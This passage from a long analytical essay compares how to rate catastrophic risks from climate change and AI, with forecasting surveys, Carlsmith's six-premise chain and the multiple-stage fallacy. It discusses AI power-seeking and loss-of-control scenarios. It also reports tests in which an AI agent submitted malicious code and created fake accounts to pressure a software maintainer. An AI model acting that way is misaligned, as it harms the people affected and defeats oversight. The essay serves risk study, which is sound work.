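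### What superforecasters and UNEP add

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked its superforecasters 22 questions about climate change. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Ten subject experts commented on the first answers, and the forecasters could then revise them. The forecasters expected droughts and floods to increase, but slowly enough for people to adapt, and they expected crop yields to rise over every period. Almost all thought climate change could be catastrophic without ending humanity, and they saw some chance of billions of deaths.

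Even so, their combined forecast was a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. That is a thousand times Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 for indirect existential risk. The forecast's wording explains some of the gap, because it includes a nuclear war that kills everyone and would not have happened without warming. It probably can't explain all of it, because Halstead counted such wars too and existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The 1% also seems at odds with the forecasters' view that extinction was so hard to imagine. Their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, so it is little help in judging their forecast of a 1% chance over most of a century.

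Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) describes a UNEP report from September that warns of a greater risk of irreversible changes, including the loss of the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets and the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Halstead had earlier cited models that put the chance of the currents collapsing at 1% to 5% for 4°C of warming, and thought the models probably understated it. He expected a collapse to weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, with potentially dire results for the people who depend on them. A rater would still have to estimate how many of those people would die, given time to prepare and help from other countries.

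The climate rating also depends on what happens with AI. One participant in the online discussion thought most of the severe damage from climate change would come after 2050, perhaps nearer 2070. By then, powerful AI might already have caused a disaster, or it might have made removing carbon dioxide from the air cheap. On this view, climate change threatens civilisation mainly if technology advances slowly. The participant thought slow progress was a real possibility, so the argument lowers the climate estimate without making it negligible.

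### What the AI rating rests on

For AI, the evidence at every step is newer. The basic argument is that a system with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. This shows how a catastrophe could happen, but not how often to expect one.

The best evidence on the first step is the pace of progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied internal data from the developer Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. If so, faster progress could lead to still faster progress, leaving society less time to adapt.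 But the estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate as they can check a temperature record.

On the second step, developers and government testers have now observed AI agents misbehaving. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute reported no resulting harm. Open Philanthropy's staff had no comparable evidence when they filled in the AI row in 2015.

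These cases make it harder to argue that AI systems will do what their developers intend. They don't show that any system has a lasting goal of its own, since an agent may break rules just to finish an ordinary task. The 19 cases also don't give a rate, because the total depends on how many tasks the agents carried out and on what the company looked for and chose to publish.

For the last step in the AI rating, raters have only arguments and forecasts. This is a weakness, but the last step in the climate rating has much the same one, because warming has not killed a tenth of humanity in modern times either.

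### What AI experts forecast in 2026

The fullest recent set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, the institute asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. Slow progress means that AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

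The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also divided each expert's AI figure by that expert's total. AI's median share of the total risk was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

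These figures allow a rough comparison between AI and all other causes, including climate change. With rapid progress, the other causes account for about 5%, which is the total of 15% minus AI's 10%. With slow progress, AI's 2% is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and the other causes again account for about 5%. These results are approximate because medians don't strictly add or divide in this way. The experts seem to have thought that rapid progress would add danger from AI without much changing the danger from other sources.

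If AI progress is rapid, AI is about twice as likely as all the other causes together to kill a tenth of humanity, so it ranks well above climate change whatever climate's share of the 5% is. If progress is slow, the ranking is less clear, because the 5% also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and the experts did not divide it up. Climate change would have to account for two-fifths of it to equal AI's risk. These estimates all come from people who work on AI. They know the technology best, but they may have entered the field because they thought it would be unusually powerful.

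The experts disagreed about what belongs in the AI row. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. The overlap between rows therefore affects these shares too.

Forecasts varied greatly with the severity of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance of it by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

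Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill 10% of humanity, which could make a catastrophe on that scale less likely. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models were already public.

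The survey also covered harms that a count of deaths would leave out. With rapid progress, the median expert thought there was about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today, and a 5% chance of at least five. Without any assumption about progress, the median forecast was little change in the number. A lasting authoritarian regime could count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress, or to $46 billion with slow progress.

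### What "highly uncertain" hides

New evidence can change one row's rating much more than another's, even if the two are equally uncertain today. Suppose a rater accepts the experts' figures and, for simplicity, assumes that progress will be either slow or rapid. If the chance of rapid progress is p, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% + 8% × p. A rater who puts p at 10% should therefore say 2.8%, and one who puts it at 90% should say 9.2%. Most of that difference will disappear by 2030, when everyone can see how far AI has come. METR's findings should already move a rater towards the higher figure, but how far depends on whether faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

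The climate row has no comparable deadline. Estimates of warming will steadily improve, but this will change the rating only modestly, as the example with the doubled tail showed. The large disagreement is over how societies respond to pressure, and researchers may not learn much about that until the pressure is severe. A study of how several simultaneous harvest failures would affect trade and war would probably inform the climate rating more than another study of the temperature in 2100.

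The phrase also makes it easy to judge the rows by different standards. The climate row starts with well-tested physics, and a reader may become confident in the whole row, including the final step, where the physics hardly applies. Someone who rejects an AI estimate because it has no base rate should also ask for the base rate of warming that ends in a global war. A funder could prevent this by rating the evidence for each step separately. The climate cell might then read "strong on warming, weak on war and collapse", and the AI cell "growing on capability and misbehaviour, weak on catastrophe".

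## Estimating a scenario in which several things must go wrong

After weighing the evidence for each step of a scenario, a rater has to combine those judgements into one likelihood. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on how the rater divides the scenario into steps and on whether the disaster could also happen some other way.

### Chains and routes

The probability of a conjunctive scenario, in which several things must all happen, is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. With three steps, and a bar that stands for "given", the rule is:

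P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The steps don't have to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, because estimating each step's probability "given" the earlier ones accounts for any connection between them. If heavy rain falls on 10% of days and a road floods on half of those days, the chance of both on any one day is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If the road floods on 6% of all days, multiplying 10% by that overall rate would give only 0.6%, about one-eighth of the correct figure.

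Splitting a scenario has practical advantages. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends it because assessors find one step easier to estimate than a whole scenario, and because they can record their evidence and assumptions for each one. The drawback is that small errors multiply:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.6% |
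| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |

Few people could say with confidence whether a step in an AI or climate scenario has a probability of 0.6 or 0.8. In a five-step scenario, using 0.8 instead of 0.6 for every step makes the overall probability about four times as high.

A disjunctive scenario can come about by any of several routes, so extra routes raise its probability. The easiest way to calculate that probability is to find the chance that none of the routes happens and subtract it from one. If three independent routes each have a one in six chance (about 17%), the chance of at least one is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. This figure depends on the routes being independent. The total would be only 17% if all three always happened together, and 50% if no two could happen together.

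Many scenarios mix the two structures. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe one in which AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁) and takes over the important decisions (p₂). Disaster then follows if its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃). It also follows if the goals are right at first but the AI can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The total is:

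P(disaster) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every p is 0.5, misalignment from the start contributes 12.5% and later failure about 6%, for a total of 19%. A rater who overlooked later failure would miss a third of the risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out. He estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

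| Premise, given the earlier ones | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
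| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only a 40% probability, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. Companies would also have reasons to avoid systems they couldn't trust, such as liability and public backlash. On premise 4, he thought smaller accidents might first prompt people to fix the problem. Premise 5 requires a far worse outcome than $1 trillion in damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But he thought a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

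He did not put much weight on the exact result. His main estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Using low figures for every premise gave about 1%, and using high figures gave about 40%. He also described the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this.

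In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced a lot since he chose the original figures, and companies now sell AI agents. A rater who put each of the first two premises at 95% today and kept his figures for the other four would get about 9%.

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own figures. Half of them put the overall risk at 2% or less, but the full range ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Good Judgment later put the same premises to its superforecasters. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares their medians with the figures of two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad:

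| Premise | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 44% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 65% | 1% | 0.00002% |

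Kokotajlo and Thorstad agree almost exactly on when such systems will be possible, and most of the gap between their estimates comes from premises 3 and 5. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that the case for power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power as a means of achieving them. He concludes that the leading defences do not establish a strong enough version. That is a good reason to lower the probability of premise 3. But a claim that nobody has established may still be true, so a figure as low as 0.1% needs positive reasons to think the claim is false.

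The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. This could be harmless, because the medians don't have to multiply to the overall estimate. The person in the middle on premise 3 may be far from the middle on premise 5. The gap could also mean that people give lower answers when they work through a series of premises than when they judge the outcome directly. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is also well above the product of his estimates for the premises, even though one person's estimates should multiply to their overall figure.

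### A parallel chain for climate change

Here is a similar chain for the worst climate scenario, in which warming leads to war and collapse. The numbers are invented to show the method, although the first is close to the 24% chance of passing 3°C from the two warming curves. Each event has to happen by 2100.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Invented chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The world is on course for more than 3°C of warming by 2100 | 25% | 25% |
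| 2. Harvests fail repeatedly in several major farming regions | 40% | 10% |
| 3. Shortages cause a war between nuclear-armed states that would not otherwise have happened | 10% | 1% |
| 4. The two sides use large numbers of nuclear weapons | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5. More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 50% | 0.1% |
| 6. Civilisation collapses and never recovers | 10% | 0.01% |

The product is 1 in 1,000 for a global catastrophe and 1 in 10,000 for an existential one. But the chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Harvests might fail repeatedly with less than 3°C of warming. If that had a 10% chance and the later steps stayed the same, it would add 75% × 10% × 10% × 20% × 50%, or 0.075%, to the risk of a global catastrophe, raising it from 0.1% to 0.175%. A dispute over a river could also start a war without any failed harvests, and a famine could kill many people without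 a war.

This chain has six steps, as Carlsmith's does, yet its final product is about 500 times smaller. The difference comes entirely from the chances in the cells, so a scenario's likelihood can't be judged from the number of steps alone. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the product if the rater is consistent. A step with a 40% chance might become one with an 80% chance followed by one with a 50% chance. But if the rater gives both halves 50% because each seems uncertain, the 40% becomes 25% without any new evidence.

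### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks errors like this are so common that people should avoid the method. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied 50% × 50%, or 25%.

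The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people. The clearer mistake was in the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, Silver's view of him as a weak candidate was probably wrong, and his chances at stages five and six should have been much higher than 50%. Yudkowsky put this problem "first and foremost" in his original post, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but Arbital suggests that people who merely imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than they would if it really happened.

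Two other problems also lower the estimate. People avoid assigning probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. They also treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

A more recent argument concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI in five stages:

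- someone builds superintelligent agents (90%)
- ordinary training leaves them misaligned (30%)
- better alignment methods also fail (30%)
- nobody shuts the project down after a near miss (40%)
- the AI is able to defeat humanity (80%)

The product is 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already addressed that objection, saying that each probability was conditional on the earlier failures having happened.

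Harms did not think this was enough, because people can tell themselves that they are conditioning on the earlier stages without changing their figures very much. That worry seems fair here, because if ordinary training had failed to align a superintelligent AI, alignment would have turned out to be hard, and better methods would be more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth stages to 60% each would triple the result to 7.8%. The structure of the argument doesn't show whether 30% or 60% is right, so Harms also had to dispute the stages one by one.

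Harms gave an example in which the same mistake leads to too much pessimism. Someone might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds cautious for a distant year such as 2093. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of disaster over the century. The evidence supports 99% no better than 99.9%, which would imply about a 10% chance.

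### Is an AI disaster really conjunctive?

Soares made a more radical objection in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that splitting the scenario into steps had produced it. Soares's own figures for a shorter, three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he worked quickly through all six premises he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

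Carlsmith had written the shorter version to reduce the effect of the number of premises. He had also written versions about what would go right, because people may think it wiser to be sceptical and give any claim a low probability. These versions replaced each premise with its opposite, so that humanity would be safe if any one of the opposites were true. Soares replied that they did not address his own objection, because he thought survival itself required several things to happen together. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that took it seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates, but they show how cautious-sounding numbers can lead to the opposite conclusion.

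Carlsmith replied that the example works only if survival really requires all three conditions. People might have less than 20 years and still succeed. If humanity had even a 50% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions failed, its overall chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%.

He also thought that some claims are conjunctive, such as a prediction that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying small probabilities is the right way to judge that prediction. For AI, he thought at least two or three claims were separate enough that reasonable people could accept one and doubt another. These were that the technology will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. He doubted that routes outside his premises made up anything close to half of the total risk.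 If he was right, the total would be less than twice his estimate.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin above 90% and wrote that most possible outcomes lead to it. He accepted that multiplying the chances of things that must go right can also mislead. If humanity solved one of the problems, it would probably be competent enough to solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of separate estimates. He was pessimistic mainly because he doubted that humanity was that competent, citing the response to Covid-19.

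MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also uses the word "disjunctive", but for a narrower claim. It argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. This raises the probability of one step in the chain, but the scenario still requires someone to build the system and give it the wrong goals.

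The dispute is therefore partly about which diagram to draw, so better estimates for Carlsmith's six cells would not settle it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that both the structure of AI scenarios and the values to put into them remain contested.

### Counting every kind of AI catastrophe

One way to avoid missing routes is to start with all catastrophes of a given kind and divide them into groups that don't overlap. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* does this for AGI. The estimate has three parts:

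1. In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying gives 17%. Dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%, the chance of an AGI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.
2. The authors drew a tree with branches for how intense the competition between developers is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether they are aligned. From this they estimated that 35% of the catastrophes would involve loss of control. The other 65% would include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI had made more likely or worse.
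3. They estimated how often humanity would fail to recover. This came to about 63% of the loss-of-control cases and 35% of the others.

Multiplying these figures gives about 6% for loss of control and 12% for all routes. Catastrophes without loss of control are easier to recover from, but there are enough of them to contribute just as much risk.

One weakness of this approach is that dividing by 65% assumes every AI catastrophe before 2100 requires AGI by 2070. If AGI arrived in 2080 and then caused a catastrophe, the Metaculus forecast would include it but the 65% would not, so the 26% may be too high. The 12% estimate is also compared with a Metaculus figure of 12% for near-extinction from AI, but only the first assumes AGI by 2070. Multiplying it by 65% to remove that assumption lowers it to 7.6%. The two figures also aren't independent, because both start from the same 17%.

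### When detail makes a story too convincing

People also make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more likely than a simple one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment they ran in the early 1980s, one group of forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's event included suspensions that followed an invasion. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

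The conjunction fallacy can affect both rows of a risk table. A vivid account of failed monsoons, refugees and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan may feel more likely than "climate change contributes to a major war", though it can't be. An account of an AI that copies itself, hires people online and orders a virus from a laboratory may mislead in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog cited the fallacy to defend reasoning in stages, since multiplying probabilities is the usual way to correct for it. Arbital warns that readers who know about the fallacy may find a misleading list of stages especially persuasive.

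A long list of routes to disaster can also mislead. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* starts by noting that people find middling probabilities reasonable. Ten independent routes at a modest-sounding 10% each give a total of 65%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. The routes may also share a requirement. Ten ways for a misaligned AI to seize power all require a misaligned AI, so if the chance of there being one is 20%, the total can't exceed 20%.

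### When the argument itself may be wrong

A chain with several small numbers can produce a very low risk, and then the likeliest way for the disaster to happen may be that the chain was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

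P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The chance that the argument is right contributes just under 1 in a million to the total risk, and the chance that it is wrong contributes 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

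The same correction hardly affects a large estimate. In the table below, the first column contains estimates from earlier in the discussion, and the next two columns are invented:

| Original estimate | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, AI: 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Halstead, indirect climate risk: 0.001% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
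| Carlsmith, AI: 5% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |

Thorstad's figure rises about 2,500-fold, even though the table gives his argument a 99% chance of being sound. To keep his estimate as low as it was, he would have to be almost certain of his reasoning or think the risk is tiny even if that reasoning is wrong.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors.

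Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. They treat calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds, so the chance that the argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

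Economic arguments that climate damage will stay small are most vulnerable to the second kind of mistake because their models leave out war, an omission that rechecking the calculations would not fix.

Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of 1 in a million, because almost any other value would be higher. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk can still count as very small even though every argument could be flawed, because a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each put the risk at 1 in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the total risk is only about 2 in a million.

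The formula can also exaggerate a risk if the rater sets P(X | not A) too high. A flaw in an argument that something is safe does not make it dangerous. The right figure is the probability the rater would have given X without the argument, which may be extremely small for a far-fetched danger.

### When to mark a row "conjunctive"

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote "somewhat conjunctive" beside the worst climate scenario in 2015 but apparently not beside the worst AI scenario. Carlsmith later gave the AI scenario six premises and rated five of them between 40% and 80%, so on his figures it deserves the same flag. On Soares's figures it doesn't, because he put none of the six below 85%. The flag therefore depends on how doubtful a rater finds the steps, and a rater can use this checklist to decide:

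1. Write down the outcome, with its threshold and date, and then the steps that lead to it.
2. Ask of each step whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, describe that case as a separate route.
3. Merge steps that would almost certainly happen together.
4. Estimate each remaining step as if the earlier ones were already in the news, and ask what else they would have taught you.
5. Estimate the routes that skip a step. Add them if they can't happen together, and otherwise allow for the overlap.
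6. Judge the outcome directly as well. If that figure and the calculated one differ by more than a factor of three, find out why before choosing either.
7. List what would have to go right to avoid the outcome, and check that the chance of avoiding it and the chance of the outcome add up to 100%.
8. If the result is below about 1 in 1,000, add an allowance for a flaw in the argument.
9. Mark the row "conjunctive" only if at least two steps remain seriously doubtful given the earlier ones, and the routes that skip them carry little of the risk.
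10. Apply the same test, in the same detail, to every other row.

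## Collecting ratings from several people and combining them

Even when someone works through a scenario carefully, the result is only one person's estimate. Carlsmith's reviewers all started from the same six premises, but their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. If a table had used only one reviewer's estimate, its figure would have depended heavily on which reviewer was asked.

A group can do better by collecting several people's ratings in five steps:

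1. Choose the raters before finding out what they think, and write down how you chose them.
2. Give them all the same definitions, and collect each person's estimate in private.
3. Ask them to explain their reasons to one another.
4. Let them revise their estimates, and keep both versions.
5. Combine the estimates by a rule you settled on beforehand, and publish the spread next to the result.

The middle three steps are essentially the Delphi technique. The biggest attempt to apply them to catastrophic risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

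### Choosing the raters

Asking a different group can change an estimate tenfold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard University talk about Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question, and their median estimate was 5%.

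People who go to an evening talk with that title are more likely than most to be worried already. Respondents to the Harvard survey also had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, an assumption the 2023 survey did not include. The Harvard survey offered seven bands, with three above 60% and only one below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%.

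The ratings also depended on when the audience was asked. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then responded to objections from Kestin and questions from the audience. When the audience answered again after the event, the median had risen to the 60–80% band. These medians come from the 89 people who completed both surveys. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure the second time and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one.

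The XPT had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap the two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how the experts were recruited (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. The organisers recruited roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, so they had more experts on AI than on climate change.

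Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning that they don't represent experts in general. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement tend to take extinction risks seriously, so this may have raised the experts' figures. But the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three told Karger they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, and their absence may have raised the superforecasters' figures.

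For a table comparing climate change with AI, it would make sense to recruit raters from both fields and some from neither, and to have everyone rate both risks. If climate scientists rated only climate change and AI researchers rated only AI, a difference in the ratings might just reflect a difference between the two professions.

### How the XPT worked

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, so that everyone would forecast the same events. The participants then went through four stages:

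1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each contained both kinds of people, who debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

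Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. They all answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

The first forecasts were private but not fully independent. The briefing notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, and the AI experts' first median for extinction was 6%. The experts might have reached a similar figure anyway, but a blank sheet like Aird's would have made it easier to tell whether the notes had influenced them.

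The organisers rewarded both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For short-range forecasts, they set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best score on average when they state what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 90%.

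A rule like this helps little with very rare events. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores practically zero. The difference is too small to give anyone a reason to work out which forecast is better. Events in 2100 are also too far off for a small payment to motivate many people.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute for such questions. The organisers put accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams learn within days how well they did. If they can't collude and each expects the other to think hard, the best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer and assume that the other team will do the same.

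Karger and other researchers tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy and asked another to predict what superforecasters would say. These two groups did about equally well, and both did better than a group with no reward. The test can't show that the method works for questions about 2100. If forecasters share a mistaken belief with the people whose answers they are predicting, the scoring rewards them for repeating it.

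In the XPT, participants first gave their own long-range forecasts, with no reward for accuracy. They then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and those predictions counted towards a reward. The medians usually cited come from the unrewarded forecasts.

### What the forecasters thought

Most of the medians for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Karger's interview. Catastrophe has the usual 10% threshold. In the AI and nuclear war rows, "experts" means people who work on that row's subject.

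| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts divided by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | 1 |

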